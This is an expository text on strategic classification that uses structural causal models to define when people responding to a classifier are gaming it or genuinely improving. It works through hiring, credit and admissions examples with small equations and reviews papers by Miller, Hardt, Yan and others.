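# Gaming and improvement under classifiers: definitions from structural causal models

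## Classifiers, responding agents and structural causal models

Strategic classification is the part of machine learning theory that studies how people change in response to a classifier that scores them, and what whoever runs the classifier should do about it. A classifier is a rule that turns measurements of a person into a score or a decision. Examples include credit scoring, exam grading and programs that sort job applications. People who know roughly how such a rule works often change something about themselves or their application before it is applied to them.

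Suppose a software company has more applicants than it can interview, so it fits a classifier to records of past hires. One input is each applicant's open-source work, meaning code written for projects that anyone may read and use. When applicants learn this, some polish their CVs and others start contributing to open-source projects in the evenings. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) builds its account around this case, and much of the later work starts from that account.

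The applicant is the *agent*, the person or organisation that the classifier scores and that can change some of the measurements at a cost. The company is the *decision-maker*, which chooses and uses the classifier (papers also say principal, institution, firm or learner). The measurements are the *features*, written x. The *outcome*, Y, is the quality the decision-maker cares about, in this case engineering skill. The *prediction*, Ŷ = f(x), is what the classifier computes from the features. The company knows Ŷ when it decides, but learns about Y later, from how the new engineer works. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023) point out in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* that if the company could measure skill beforehand, it would select on skill.

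The older literature is ambiguous about whether an applicant who changes her features also changes her true quality. According to Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, it assumed that features have no causal effect on outcomes, so a strategic agent could only be trying to deceive. But many of the same papers posit a "qualification function" that maps a person's features to her true quality. Miller and colleagues observe that such a function, taken as a causal claim, is the strongest one possible, because it means that features produce quality with no noise. The notation fits either reading. Choosing between them requires specifying what causes what, and structural causal models are the standard way to do that.

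### How agents respond

The model of the agent comes first, because it is simple and nearly everyone uses it. An agent with features x has a set of available actions. Action a moves her features to x + a and costs her c(a; x), where the *cost function* c covers money, time, effort and anything else she would rather not spend. The x after the semicolon is there because the same step can be cheap for one person and expensive for another. Her *best response* is the action that maximises

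f(x + a) − c(a; x),

the benefit she gets from the classifier minus what the change costs her.

In a simple example, an agent has a single feature z, the classifier outputs f(z) = z, and raising the feature by a costs the agent ½a². She maximises z + a − ½a², which peaks at a = 1, so every agent moves up by one, wherever she started. If the classifier instead sets a pass mark of 2, and passing earns an interview worth 1 to the agent, an agent below the mark needs a step of 2 − z. She takes it if ½(2 − z)² is at most 1, so her gap can be at most √2, about 1.41. Agents between roughly 0.59 and 2 all move to exactly 2, and everyone else stays put. If the cost doubles to a², only agents within 1 of the mark move, so who moves depends on the cost function as well as the classifier.

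Real people do not optimise exactly, and some results do not require them to. Miller and colleagues define an ε-best response, for ε between 0 and 1, as any action that earns the agent at least a fraction ε of the highest net benefit she could have had, and their main theorems hold for such agents. Yan and colleagues use a slightly different formulation, in which the agent has a fixed budget b and gets the highest score she can with c no greater than b, so unspent budget is worth nothing to her. Current papers still assume best response. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) does so for agents who may raise their real qualifications in response to a classifier, and leaves causal models for future work.

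The terms f, c and a do not determine Y. x + a is a list of features, and two applicants can end up with the same list but quite different amounts of skill.

### A model of training, skill and portfolios

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one for each variable, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as four things together: the background variables U, which factors outside the model determine; the variables V that the model explains; the functions that assign each member of V its value; and a probability distribution over U. Miller and colleagues give a small example with three equations, which makes a convenient test case for everything that follows if X stands for training, Y for engineering skill and Z for the score of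 a portfolio of past work:

X := U_X

Y := X + U_Y

Z := Y + U_Z

The three noise terms are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). An average applicant therefore has a value of zero, and negative values are common. U_X represents whatever makes people train more or less, such as free time. U_Y represents everything besides training that affects skill, such as aptitude. U_Z represents whatever makes a portfolio look better or worse than its owner's skill warrants.

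The assignment Y := X + U_Y means that training produces skill, so raising an applicant's skill by some other route would not change how many hours she had trained. The equation Y = X + U_Y has no such direction, since it can be rearranged as X = Y − U_Y.

The *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here X → Y → Z. If following arrows leads from one variable to another, the first is an *ancestor* of the second, and the second is a *descendant* of the first. So X is an ancestor of Y and Z, and Z is a descendant of both. Some texts also count a variable as its own descendant, but that would be confusing here. No arrow runs directly from X to Z, because in this model training improves a portfolio only through skill. The graph holds less information than the equations, since Y := 5X + U_Y would give the same graph. The graph must also contain no loops, which is a real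 restriction because people who get good at something often go on to practise it more.

The classifier adds one more equation. If the company scores applicants on the portfolio alone, then Ŷ := f(Z), and an arrow runs from Z to Ŷ. Y and Ŷ are separate variables in the graph, and an action can affect one without affecting the other.

Features differ in their causal relation to the outcome. Training is a *causal feature*, an ancestor of Y. The portfolio score is a *downstream feature*, a descendant of Y, often called a proxy. To include a *spurious feature*, the model needs a fourth variable, such as the number of course certificates an applicant lists, W := X + U_W, where U_W is another independent standard normal noise term. Training affects both certificates and skill, so W and Y have a correlation of exactly ½ even though neither affects the other. The standard example, used in the Stanford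 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, is a barometer that drops shortly before a storm because low air pressure causes both.

A company that only wanted to predict skill would prefer the downstream feature Z, which has a correlation of about 0.82 with skill, against 0.71 for X. W is the least predictive, and it adds nothing for a company that already has X, since W is informative about skill only through training. This preference for proxies is common outside the example too. Yan and colleagues note that two of the most important factors in PhD admissions, recommendation letters and earlier papers, are effects of research ability.

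### Hard and soft interventions

There are two standard ways to model an agent's change to a feature as an intervention on the equations. In a *hard intervention*, she sets the variable to a fixed value and its usual causes no longer affect it, so the arrows into it disappear from the graph. In a *soft intervention*, she adds an amount to the variable while its usual causes still affect it, so all the arrows stay.

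For the portfolio score, a hard intervention replaces Z := Y + U_Z with Z := 3, and a soft one replaces it with Z := Y + U_Z + 1. Take an applicant whose noise terms are U_X = 1, U_Y = 2 and U_Z = −1. She has X = 1, Y = 3 and Z = 2, so she is more skilled than her training would suggest, and her portfolio score understates her skill. Either intervention raises her score to 3 and leaves her skill at 3. If she also trains more and reaches X = 2, her skill rises to 4. Under the hard intervention her score stays at 3, because it no longer depends on her skill. Under the soft one it is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. Yan and colleagues choose soft interventions for this reason, while Miller and colleagues use hard ones, and the choice can change conclusions about the same behaviour.

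In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines use income as an example of a soft intervention. An experimenter could in principle assign people's incomes at random, but this would be very expensive, and it would be wrong to leave some people too poor to live. Paying each person an extra $10,000 a year is feasible, and their incomes would still depend on their education and their parents.

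Names for interventions vary. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) lists "surgical", "ideal", "independent" and "structural" as names for hard interventions or close variants, and "dependent" and "parametric" for soft ones. "Soft" can also cover more than adding a constant. *SCOUT* (2026), a method for recovering causal graphs from experiments, distinguishes shifts of the noise from changes to its scale and changes to the function itself. Yan and colleagues' agents make shifts, so from here on "soft" refers only to shifts.

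### Counterfactuals in three steps

A *counterfactual* is the value a variable would have had if the same agent, with the same noise terms, had acted differently. The calculation above took her noise terms as known, but normally we have to infer them from what we can observe. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives the procedure in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

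Say the company has somehow measured all three variables for one applicant (X = 1, Y = 3, Z = 2) and wants to know how skilled she would have been with X = 2.

1. Infer the noise from the observations. U_Y = Y − X = 2, and U_Z = Z − Y = −1.
2. Change the equation. Strike out X := U_X and write X := 2.
3. Recompute with the old noise. Y = 2 + 2 = 4, and Z = 4 − 1 = 3.

Her skill would have been 4 and her portfolio score 3. The observations describe the world in which she trained only to X = 1, so we have to use them before changing the equation.

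More realistically, the company sees X = 1 and Z = 2 and has no measurement of skill. The first step then yields a distribution for U_Y instead of a number. The company knows that U_Y + U_Z = Z − X = 1. Since the two terms have the same distribution, its best guess is that each contributed half, and U_Y is normal with mean ½ and variance ½. Her actual skill is therefore about 1.5, and with X = 2 it would have been about 2.5. Both estimates are uncertain, but the company knows that she would have gained exactly 1, because the equation is additive. If skill were training multiplied by aptitude, the gain would depend on her aptitude, which the company cannot observe.

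Miller and colleagues treat every response to a classifier as a counterfactual. An agent chooses her action based on the features she already has, so her outcome afterwards is what Y would have been had her features been Δ(x), her features after the best response, given that they were in fact x. They intervene only on the features she alters directly. If she trains more and leaves her portfolio alone, the portfolio still follows its own equation and improves with her skill.

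### Observing, intervening, and asking about one agent

Three questions about a portfolio score of 3 sound alike and have different answers.

| Question | Notation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the average skill of applicants whose score turns out to be 3? | E[Y given Z = 3] | 2 |
| What would average skill be if someone set every applicant's score to 3? | E[Y given do(Z = 3)] | 0 |
| What would this applicant's skill have been had she set her score to 3? | Y with Z := 3, her own noise terms | 3 |

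The observational answer is 2 because high scores tend to belong to skilled people, and the best estimate of Y from Z alone is two thirds of Z. The interventional answer is 0 because setting everyone's score to 3 does not change anyone's skill, so the average remains 0. The counterfactual answer is 3 because the applicant had a skill of 3 and would have kept it. Following Pearl, Bareinboim and colleagues describe the three as seeing, doing and imagining, and call the corresponding levels associational, interventional and counterfactual.

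For training, seeing and doing happen to agree. Applicants with X = 2 have an average skill of 2, and setting everyone's training to 2 would also produce an average of 2, since nothing else links X to Y. Data of the observational kind could never confirm this agreement, though. Suppose skill came first and skilled people sought out more training:

Y := √2 · V_Y

X := ½Y + √½ · V_X

Z := Y + U_Z

Let V_X, V_Y and U_Z again be independent standard normals. X, Y and Z then have the same joint distribution as before, so no number of applicant records could distinguish the two models. In the second model, however, making everyone train would leave average skill at 0. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from one level are almost always insufficient to answer questions at higher levels.

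Experiments can show the effects of an intervention that observation alone may not reveal, but they do not always show what would have happened to a particular individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Ted, who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Among people like him, 11 per cent of those exposed and 6 per cent of those unexposed develop the disease. Even if the two groups differ only in exposure, the probability that Ted would have avoided cancer without the asbestos could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1, because we cannot tell from these figures how many of the unexposed people who fell ill would have stayed well if exposed. A bigger trial would not help because, as Pearl remarks of a similar medical case, one cannot test the same patient both with and without the treatment. Answering the question for an individual requires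 the equations themselves, or assumptions about their form. The running example is easier because its equations are given.

### What the model takes for granted

*Causal sufficiency* is the assumption that no unmeasured variable causes two variables in the graph. It holds in the running example because the noise terms are independent. It fails if family money L, which the company does not record, pays for both training and good schools that build skill directly. Suppose X := L + U_X and Y := X + L + U_Y, where L is also standard normal. Across applicants, each extra unit of training then goes with 1.5 more units of skill, but giving an applicant an extra unit of training would add only 1. Whether the assumption holds also depends on which variables are included. In the running example, it fails for certificates and skill alone, because training causes both, and holds once training is included.

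Eberhardt and Scheines call causal sufficiency unrealistic in most cases, but most theory in this area assumes it. Miller and colleagues require independent noise, and Yan and colleagues assume sufficiency outright. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, a paper on advising people rejected by a classifier, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) rely on sufficiency when they know the causal graph but not the equations.

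The usual models also assume that agents change Y only through features. An action has one component for each feature and none for the outcome, so an agent can add to X or Z but not directly to Y. Yan and colleagues give the example of a borrower who becomes more likely to repay a loan by doing something that affects repayment, such as finding a better-paid job. In the running example, this assumption means that an applicant can become a better engineer only by training, and it excludes anything she might learn by a route the company does not measure.

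## Defining gaming and improvement by where an action falls in the graph

The simplest causal definition of improvement and gaming depends only on where the changed feature sits in the causal graph, so we can call it the "positional definition". *Improvement* is an intervention on an ancestor of the outcome Y. *Gaming* is an intervention on a feature that the classifier uses but that is not an ancestor of Y, that is, a downstream or spurious feature. If Y is an applicant's skill, training more is improvement because it acts on a cause of skill, while polishing a portfolio that the classifier uses is gaming because it acts on an effect of skill. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) attributes this definition to causal work on strategic behaviour in general, and objects that people often change a feature by acting on a hidden cause of it.

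To apply the definition, the company needs to know the arrows of the graph but not the equations. For example, it must know that training produces skill, but not how much skill it produces. The applicant's beliefs and motives don't matter. If she lists more certificates because she thinks doing so makes her a better engineer, she is still gaming.

The idea predates the causal vocabulary. Miller and colleagues see it in early work on credit risk by Hand, McConway and Stanghellini. Their *Graphical models of applicants for credit* (1997) drew graphs of the influences between variables in a large dataset on unsecured personal loans. Its abstract presents the graphs as a way to trace influences and predict what applicants will do, so the paper probably anticipated the general outlook more than the definition itself.

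Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in the law review article *The Algorithm Game*, come much closer. They define gaming as a purposeful change of behaviour that affects an algorithm's estimate of a "key characteristic" without changing the characteristic itself. Their example is a programme that estimates people's health from food purchases and data from a Fitbit activity tracker. Responding by exercising and eating well is not gaming, but buying carrots without eating them and strapping the Fitbit to a dog while watching television is. They use no graph and judge each act by its result and intent. They also count an improvement as gaming if it is trivial compared with the rise in the estimate, whereas under the positional definition any intervention on an ancestor is improvement, however little it achieves.

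### A portfolio raised two ways

Suppose the company wants to predict skill as accurately as possible from training X and portfolio score Z. As before, its best guess is that U_Y is half of the difference Z − X, so the best predictor is X + (Z − X)/2 = (X + Z)/2. An applicant with x = 0 and z = 2 gets a prediction of 1, which is also her expected skill.

She can raise her portfolio score to 3 directly, for example by tidying up old projects. Or she can train until X = 1. Her expected skill then becomes 1 + 1 = 2, and her portfolio score rises, according to its own equation, to 1 + U_Y + U_Z = 3.

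| Action | Training | Portfolio | Prediction | Expected skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Set Z to 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Set X to 1 and let Z follow | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Set X to 1, let Z follow, then add 1 to it | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |

A company that looked only at portfolios could not tell an applicant who polished hers from one who trained, because both score 3. In the last row, the applicant does some of each. The definition classifies interventions on single variables, so her training is improvement, her polishing is gaming, and her action as a whole has no label. The prediction exceeds her expected skill by ½, the amount the polishing added.

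### Why only ancestors matter

The definition relies on the fact that, in a structural causal model, an agent cannot change Y by intervening only on variables that are neither Y nor ancestors of Y.

To prove this, we fix one agent's noise terms and list Y and its ancestors so that causes come before their effects, which puts Y last. Such an order exists because the graph has no loops. Any direct cause of a listed variable is itself an ancestor of Y, so it appears earlier on the list. The agent intervenes on none of the listed variables, so their equations stay the same. The first variable depends only on its own noise, so it keeps its value. Each later variable, including Y, depends only on its own noise and on earlier variables, none of which have changed, so it keeps its value too.

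In the running example, the list is X and Y. The portfolio score is not on it, so nothing an applicant does to her portfolio can change her skill.

Miller and colleagues use a version of this fact about averages. If Y causes a feature, that feature cannot also be an ancestor of Y without creating a loop, so intervening on it leaves the expected outcome unchanged. The argument above holds for each agent separately, whether the intervention is hard or soft. It also covers agents who rewire the graph. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies agents who may replace a feature's whole equation, making the feature depend on variables that did not influence it before. Any new arrow ends at the feature whose equation the agent replaced, so if that feature is not an ancestor of Y, the new arrow cannot affect Y.

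Kühne and his co-authors describe gaming as manipulating descendants of Y to change the prediction without changing Y. In their opening example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's colour and its number of safety features. Adding safety features lowers both the predicted and the true probability of a claim, while changing the colour may lower only the predicted one. This example needs a slightly wider definition of gaming, because a claim does not cause the car's colour, so colour is a spurious feature rather than a downstream one. The proof treats both kinds of feature alike.

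The ban on loops matters when a feature affects the skill it reflects. Suppose a strong portfolio gets an applicant a better job, where she learns a lot. Then an arrow leads from the portfolio back to skill. The usual fix is to treat skill this year and skill next year as separate variables, which makes the portfolio a descendant of the first and an ancestor of the second. Polishing the portfolio is then gaming if the company cares about her skill this year and improvement if it cares about her skill next year, so the label is undefined until Y has a date.

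### When acting on a cause does not help

The proof shows that an intervention on a non-ancestor of Y never changes Y, but an intervention on an ancestor might not raise it. Each of the following cases keeps training as a cause of skill but replaces the equation Y := X + U_Y with a different one.

Intervening on an ancestor of skill can reduce skill. With Y := X − ¼X² + U_Y, training helps up to X = 2 and harms beyond it, perhaps because exhausted people learn badly. An applicant who goes from 2 to 4 loses one unit of skill. Adding "in the right direction" to the definition would fix this, but the company would then need to know something about the equations as well as the arrows.

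X can also stop affecting Y above some value. If Y := min(X, 1) + U_Y, an applicant who raises X from 1 to 3 does not change Y. About 84 per cent of applicants start below 1, so a company that fitted a straight line to its records would find that training raises Y, and would keep rewarding it above 1, where it has no effect.

Intervening on a cause of an outcome can leave the outcome unchanged if a variable between them is held fixed, as with the uneaten carrots. Suppose food purchases affect diet and diet affects health: P := U_P, D := P + U_D, Y := D + U_Y. Someone who buys one more unit of healthy food and lets his diet follow gains one unit of health. If he buys the food but keeps his diet the same, he gains nothing. In the second case he has intervened on P and D, both ancestors of Y, so both interventions are improvement by position, yet he is Bambauer and Zarsky's standard example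 of a gamer.

The same problem affects the opening example of *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), the paper that gave the field its name. The paper cites the finding that the number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. If books help because children read them, the parents have acted on an ancestor of success and blocked its effect. If the number of books only reflects the parents' education, they have acted on a spurious feature. The child learns nothing in either case, but classifying the purchase by its position in the graph makes it improvement in the first case and gaming in the second.

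One variable's effects on another along different paths can cancel out. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) uses linear graphs, where the effect along a path is the product of its weights, and the total effect of one variable on another is the sum of these products over all paths from the first to the second. If an hour of training adds 1 to skill directly but also takes away an hour of sleep that would have added 1, the total effect is 1 − 1 = 0.

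Miller and colleagues give an example in which X directly causes Y, but no change to X raises the average outcome. Let Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and has mean zero. Suppose ε is +1 or −1 with equal probability. When an applicant raises X from 1 to 3, her outcome goes from 1 to 3 if her ε is +1 and from −1 to −3 if it is −1. Everyone's outcome changes by 2, but the average change is zero. X and Y are still dependent, because outcomes spread out as X grows. An applicant who knew her own ε would know whether to raise or lower X, but the company sees only X and would not know which would help her.

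So the positional definition can establish that an action is gaming, but only that it may be improvement. Miller and colleagues write that "only adaptations on causal variables can lead to improvement". Their formal definition instead uses the average change in Y, which handles all of these cases but requires more than the graph.

Another way to close the gap is to assume that effort on causal features can improve the outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) defines improvement as effort on causal features and gaming as effort on features that change the prediction but not the outcome. Its main result assumes that each causal feature has a direction, the same for all agents, in which the outcome score never falls. This excludes Y = εX, where the good direction depends on ε. The result also assumes that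 any agent whose outcome could go either way, depending on a hidden cause, can secure a good outcome with a finite change to her causal features. These strong assumptions are about the equations, so a company that knew only the graph's arrows could not check them.

### The graphs that papers assume

Papers that define gaming and improvement by where an action falls in the graph assume different graphs. Góis and colleagues use four variables: causal features, spurious features, the outcome Y and an unobserved variable U. The causal features and U affect Y. U also affects the spurious features, which have no other connection to Y. In their loan example, income may cause repayment, while education predicts repayment only because socioeconomic status affects both.

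Most people think education raises income. Adding that one arrow, from education to income, to the graph in that example would make education an ancestor of repayment, so going back to college to get a loan would count as improvement instead of gaming. The two graphs imply different patterns in data, but a bank that does not observe socioeconomic status (U) could not easily tell them apart from its records, because socioeconomic status alone would also produce a correlation between education and income.

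Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, assume nearly the same structure but leave more of it open. They split the observed features into causal ones, which affect Y, and "correlative" ones, which do not. The correlative features help predict Y because they are correlated with an unobserved cause of Y. They may be effects of that cause or share a cause with it. An agent responding to the classifier can change both kinds of feature but not the unobserved cause, so her new outcome depends on her new causal features and the same unobserved cause as before.

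The running example fits their structure if we replace the portfolio with the score on a puzzle test that reflects aptitude, R := U_Y + U_R, where U_R is another standard normal noise term. The best predictor is now X + R/2, so an applicant with x = 0 and r = 2 gets 1. Practising puzzles until R = 3 raises her prediction to 1.5 and leaves her expected skill at 1, while training until X = 1 raises both to 2. These numbers are the same as with the portfolio, but training improved her portfolio and does not change her puzzle score. If the company dropped X, training would therefore still raise her prediction if it used only the portfolio, but not if it used only the puzzle test. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's agents choose their causal and correlative features separately, so their model cannot represent a feature like the portfolio, which rises automatically when Y does.

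Some papers assume which features count as gaming and which as improvement, instead of deriving this from a causal graph. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), following earlier work by Ahmadi and colleagues, divides the features into an "improvement" set and a "gaming" set. An algorithm finds a change within the agent's budget that turns a rejection into an acceptance. The paper then computes the agent's true label from the new values of the improvement features and the old values of the gaming features. Horowitz and Rosenfeld get the same calculation in the special case where the correlative features equal the unobserved cause, because the old values still equal that cause, which the agent did not change. The calculation is only as accurate as the assumed division of features, and this approach doesn't require a causal justification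 for that division.

| Work | Features that cause Y | The other features | What the decision-maker knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Góis and colleagues | Some | Effects of a hidden cause of Y | Which features are causal |
| Horowitz and Rosenfeld | Some | Correlate with a hidden cause of Y | Which features are causal |
| Miller and colleagues | Any | Downstream or spurious | The data and the agents' costs, but not the arrows |
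| Yan and colleagues | Any | Downstream or spurious | The skeleton (the graph without arrowheads) |
| Kühne and colleagues | Any | Downstream or spurious | The whole graph, until a late section drops this |

### Two readings of the original model

Hardt and colleagues drew no causal graph for their 2015 model, and later authors disagree about what the graph should be. The model has a function h that maps an agent's features to her true classification. Miller and colleagues list h among the "qualification functions" that they read as noiseless causal claims. Yan and colleagues instead read the paper as requiring that no feature be an ancestor of Y. In their version, features may be descendants of Y or share a cause with it, but the cost of changing any shared cause must be infinite.

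The payoffs in the original paper can settle this. Hardt and colleagues describe a game between Jury, who publishes a classifier f, and Contestant, who then changes his features from x to Δ(x). Jury's payoff is the probability that

h(x) = f(Δ(x)).

The classifier sees the changed features, but h takes the original ones. Contestant's true classification is whatever it was before he responded.

In the book example, suppose that h admits children from households with at least 80 books and that each extra book costs 0.05. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a household gains 2 by being accepted and will buy extra books if they cost less than 2 in total, which means at most 39 books. If the school publishes a cut-off of 80, a household with 50 books buys 30 more for 1.50 and its child gets in. Under the formula, admitting this child is an error because h(50) is a rejection.

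If h is read as a causal equation, the child deserves a place because the household has 80 books, and the school was right to offer one. A school that published h itself could then never make a mistake, whatever households did, because it would be applying the same function to the same books. The paper would have no problem to solve. With the payoff as written there is a problem, and the solution is to raise the cut-off to 119. A household with 80 books will buy the 39 it needs for 1.95, but a household with 79 would need 40, which cost exactly 2, so it buys none. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, although some of their parents have to buy books that nobody needs.

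Yan and colleagues therefore have the better reading of this paper, and Horowitz and Rosenfeld agree. They describe the standard setting as one where changing the features doesn't change the true outcome, and show that their own model reduces to it when there are no causal features. The lack of noise in h isn't evidence against this reading. If Z := 2Y, then Y = Z/2 exactly, so Y can be computed from Z even though Z doesn't cause Y, just as a temperature can be read off a perfect thermometer.

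Yan and colleagues' condition is a little stronger than necessary, because the payoff formula requires only that the response leave Y unchanged. Y would also stay unchanged if some features caused it but nobody found them worth changing. The causal reading is right for other papers on Miller and colleagues' list. Haghtalab and colleagues, for example, look for classifiers that raise people's quality scores as much as possible, which makes sense only if changing the features changes the quality.

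Hardt and colleagues themselves define gaming without reference to causes, as the use of methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules but "give the individual an unintended advantage". A school could intend to reward reading, and not intend to reward attics full of books, without having any view about which arrows the causal graph contains.

### Unwanted improvement and defensible gaming

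Even when the graph is agreed and an action improves Y by changing one of its causes, a decision-maker may dislike the result. Efthymiou and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to lower patients' risk of cardiovascular disease. Diet affects cholesterol, and cholesterol affects the risk, so both are ancestors of Y. A patient can improve her diet or take statins, which lower cholesterol directly. Both actions count as improvement because of where they fall in the graph, but the doctor may prefer the change in diet because statins can have significant side effects.

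Efthymiou and colleagues respond by keeping the graph and adding a second classification, in which the decision-maker labels each feature as desirable or undesirable to change. They regard proxies as generally undesirable to change and causal features as possibly undesirable. This seems right, and it leaves the positional definition intact, because that definition concerns whether an action can affect Y, not whether the action is desirable. Part of the complaint about statins is also about the choice of Y. If Y were the patient's overall health, the graph would show the side effects as a second, negative path from the drugs to Y. But a decision-maker could object to a way of improving health for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as its price, and no choice of health outcome would capture that.

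The word "gaming" sounds like an accusation, and Miller and colleagues concede that labelling actions as gaming or improvement often carries a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever operates the system. They cite a study by Ziewitz of how people in search engine optimisation (the business of getting websites to rank higher) come to regard some tactics as ethical and others as unethical. They also cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that people can use gaming to exercise control over a decision rule, and that this control can be legitimate whether or not the action improves anything.

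*Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that challenges the definition. Some law schools offer golf lessons to students who have never played, because elite firms tend to hire people who fit in, and playing golf helps graduates do so. A competent graduate from a poor family might take the lessons and get the job. If Y is competence as a lawyer, golf is not an ancestor of Y, so she gamed the interview. The paper suggests that the firm may be selecting for social class, using golf as a proxy. The lessons do not change the class she comes from, so she also gamed the interview if Y is class. The label is correct in both cases, but it would be odd to blame her in either. The paper describes the lessons as a way to push back against an unjust criterion, and its model separates the quality that society cares about from the quality that the evaluator wants, because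 the two can differ.

Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" as a technical term with no blame attached. They compare it to the "game" in game theory, and say that people's motives for gaming range from parasitic to noble. They say nearly everyone does it. For example, high-school students take crash courses for the SAT, the American college admissions test, and prospective home buyers use credit cards and pay them off to build a credit history. Despite this neutral definition, Bambauer and Zarsky expect that others will tend to call it cheating when people of low status game a system, but may see the same behaviour as shrewd in people of high status.

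## Defining gaming and improvement by the change in the outcome

Miller and colleagues formally define gaming and improvement by the change in the outcome, regardless of where the changed feature is in the graph. The company publishes a classifier f, and every applicant responds to it. If average skill is higher afterwards, f *incentivises improvement*; otherwise, f *incentivises gaming*.

For agents with features x, the improvement is

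I(f; x) = E[Y_Δ(x) given x] − E[Y given x],

and for the whole population it is the average of this over all agents:

I(f) = E[Y_Δ(x)] − E[Y].

Here x is the list of all an agent's features, which in the running example are her training and her portfolio score. Δ(x) is the list after her best response to the classifier f, which affects the definition only through Δ. Y_Δ(x) is her counterfactual outcome after she changes her features to Δ(x). E averages over whatever x leaves unknown, such as aptitude.

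Suppose the company scores applicants with its best predictor of skill, (X + Z)/2, and that raising training by a and the portfolio score by b costs an applicant ½a² + ½b². Her best response is a = b = ½. An applicant who starts with x = 0 and z = 2 moves to x = ½ and z = 2½, and her expected skill rises from 1 to 1½, entirely because of the training. Every applicant makes the same changes, so I(f; x) = ½ for every x, and I(f) = ½.

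I(f; x) is an average over all agents who share the features x, not the probability that one particular applicant would improve.

### Why the original features matter

The formula conditions on x because an agent's original features are evidence about her noise terms. For example, if two applicants have no training (X = 0) and portfolio scores of 2 and −2, the company's best guesses of their skill are 1 and −1. If each trains until X = 1, the guesses become 2 and 0, so each rises by 1.

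If the company ignored the original features, it would use the interventional average E[Y given do(X = 1)], which is 1 for both applicants, and compute a gain of 0 for the first and 2 for the second. These errors cancel if both applicants respond. But usually only some people respond to a classifier with a pass mark, and if they are the ones with weak portfolios, the company will overestimate the benefit.

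*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* avoids counterfactuals by predicting an agent's new outcome from the original relationship between features and outcomes, as if she had always had her new features. For an applicant who trains and moves from (0, 2) to (1, 3), this gives the right answer, 2. For one who polishes her portfolio and moves from (0, 2) to (0, 3), it gives 1½, a gain of ½, although her outcome has not changed. The paper also assumes that the chance of a good outcome never falls as a feature rises, and its agents never lower a feature, so no response in its model can lower anyone's chance of a good outcome. It defends these assumptions for features that represent skills or real credentials instead of mere signals.

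### Why only the changed features are fixed

The formula fixes only the features whose values differ between x and Δ(x). Suppose the classifier in the food example uses both purchases and diet. If the formula fixed every feature at its value in Δ(x), then for a man who bought one more unit of healthy food, it would hold diet at its old value and show no gain in health even if he ate the food.

This rule gives the wrong result for the man who buys carrots and does not eat them. His diet has the same value before and after, so under the formula it counts as a feature he left alone and rises with his purchases, which adds a unit of health that he never gained. Soft interventions avoid the problem by representing his action as adding 1 to his purchases and subtracting 1 from the diet they would have produced, so his health stays the same.

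### The classifier as a treatment

In medical statistics, the *effect of treatment on the treated* is the average difference a treatment made to the people who received it. Miller and colleagues suggest regarding exposure to f as the treatment, so that I(f) is its average effect on Y. Everyone is exposed to f, so the treated are the whole population.

If nothing else changes in the meantime, the company could estimate I(f) by deploying f and comparing average skill before and after. But it would need to measure the skill of all applicants, and it normally learns the skill of only those it hires. To choose between classifiers before deploying any of them, it has to predict the counterfactual term from existing records.

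To define the change in outcome, Miller and colleagues refer to *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012), where the treatment is a variable such as the dose of a serum. A patient who took a high dose may wonder how he would have done on a lower one. The average outcome of everyone given the lower dose does not answer this, because people who needed the high dose may respond differently. Shpitser and Pearl extend the idea to policies that change a variable by an amount that depends on its current value. A best response Δ is such a policy, where the variable is training instead of dose.

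The simplest way to estimate such an effect is to adjust for shared causes. In the earlier model, family money L affects both training and skill, with X := L + U_X and Y := X + L + U_Y. Applicants with X = 1 have an average L of ½ and an average skill of 1½. If the company has recorded L, it can take the average skill of applicants with X = 2 at each level of L, and weight these averages by how common each level is among applicants with X = 1. The result is 2½, so one more unit of training would raise these applicants' skill by 1, not the 1½ suggested by a direct comparison with applicants at X = 2.

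If the company has not recorded L, it cannot determine the effect of training on the outcome from its records, however many it has. For a single treatment, Shpitser and Pearl prove that a known graph and observational data determine the effect exactly when no chain of hidden common causes connects the treatment to a variable it directly affects on the way to the outcome. Here L is a hidden common cause of training and skill, which training directly affects.

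An experiment may not be enough either, because it gives the average outcome for everyone, while the formula needs the average for those who start at x. When the treatment is all or nothing, the company can find that average by subtraction. Suppose half of all applicants have taken a course and average 3, and a randomised trial shows that the average would be 2 if everyone took it. The other half would then average 1 with the course. With three or more levels of treatment, there are several unknown averages, and subtraction alone cannot separate them.

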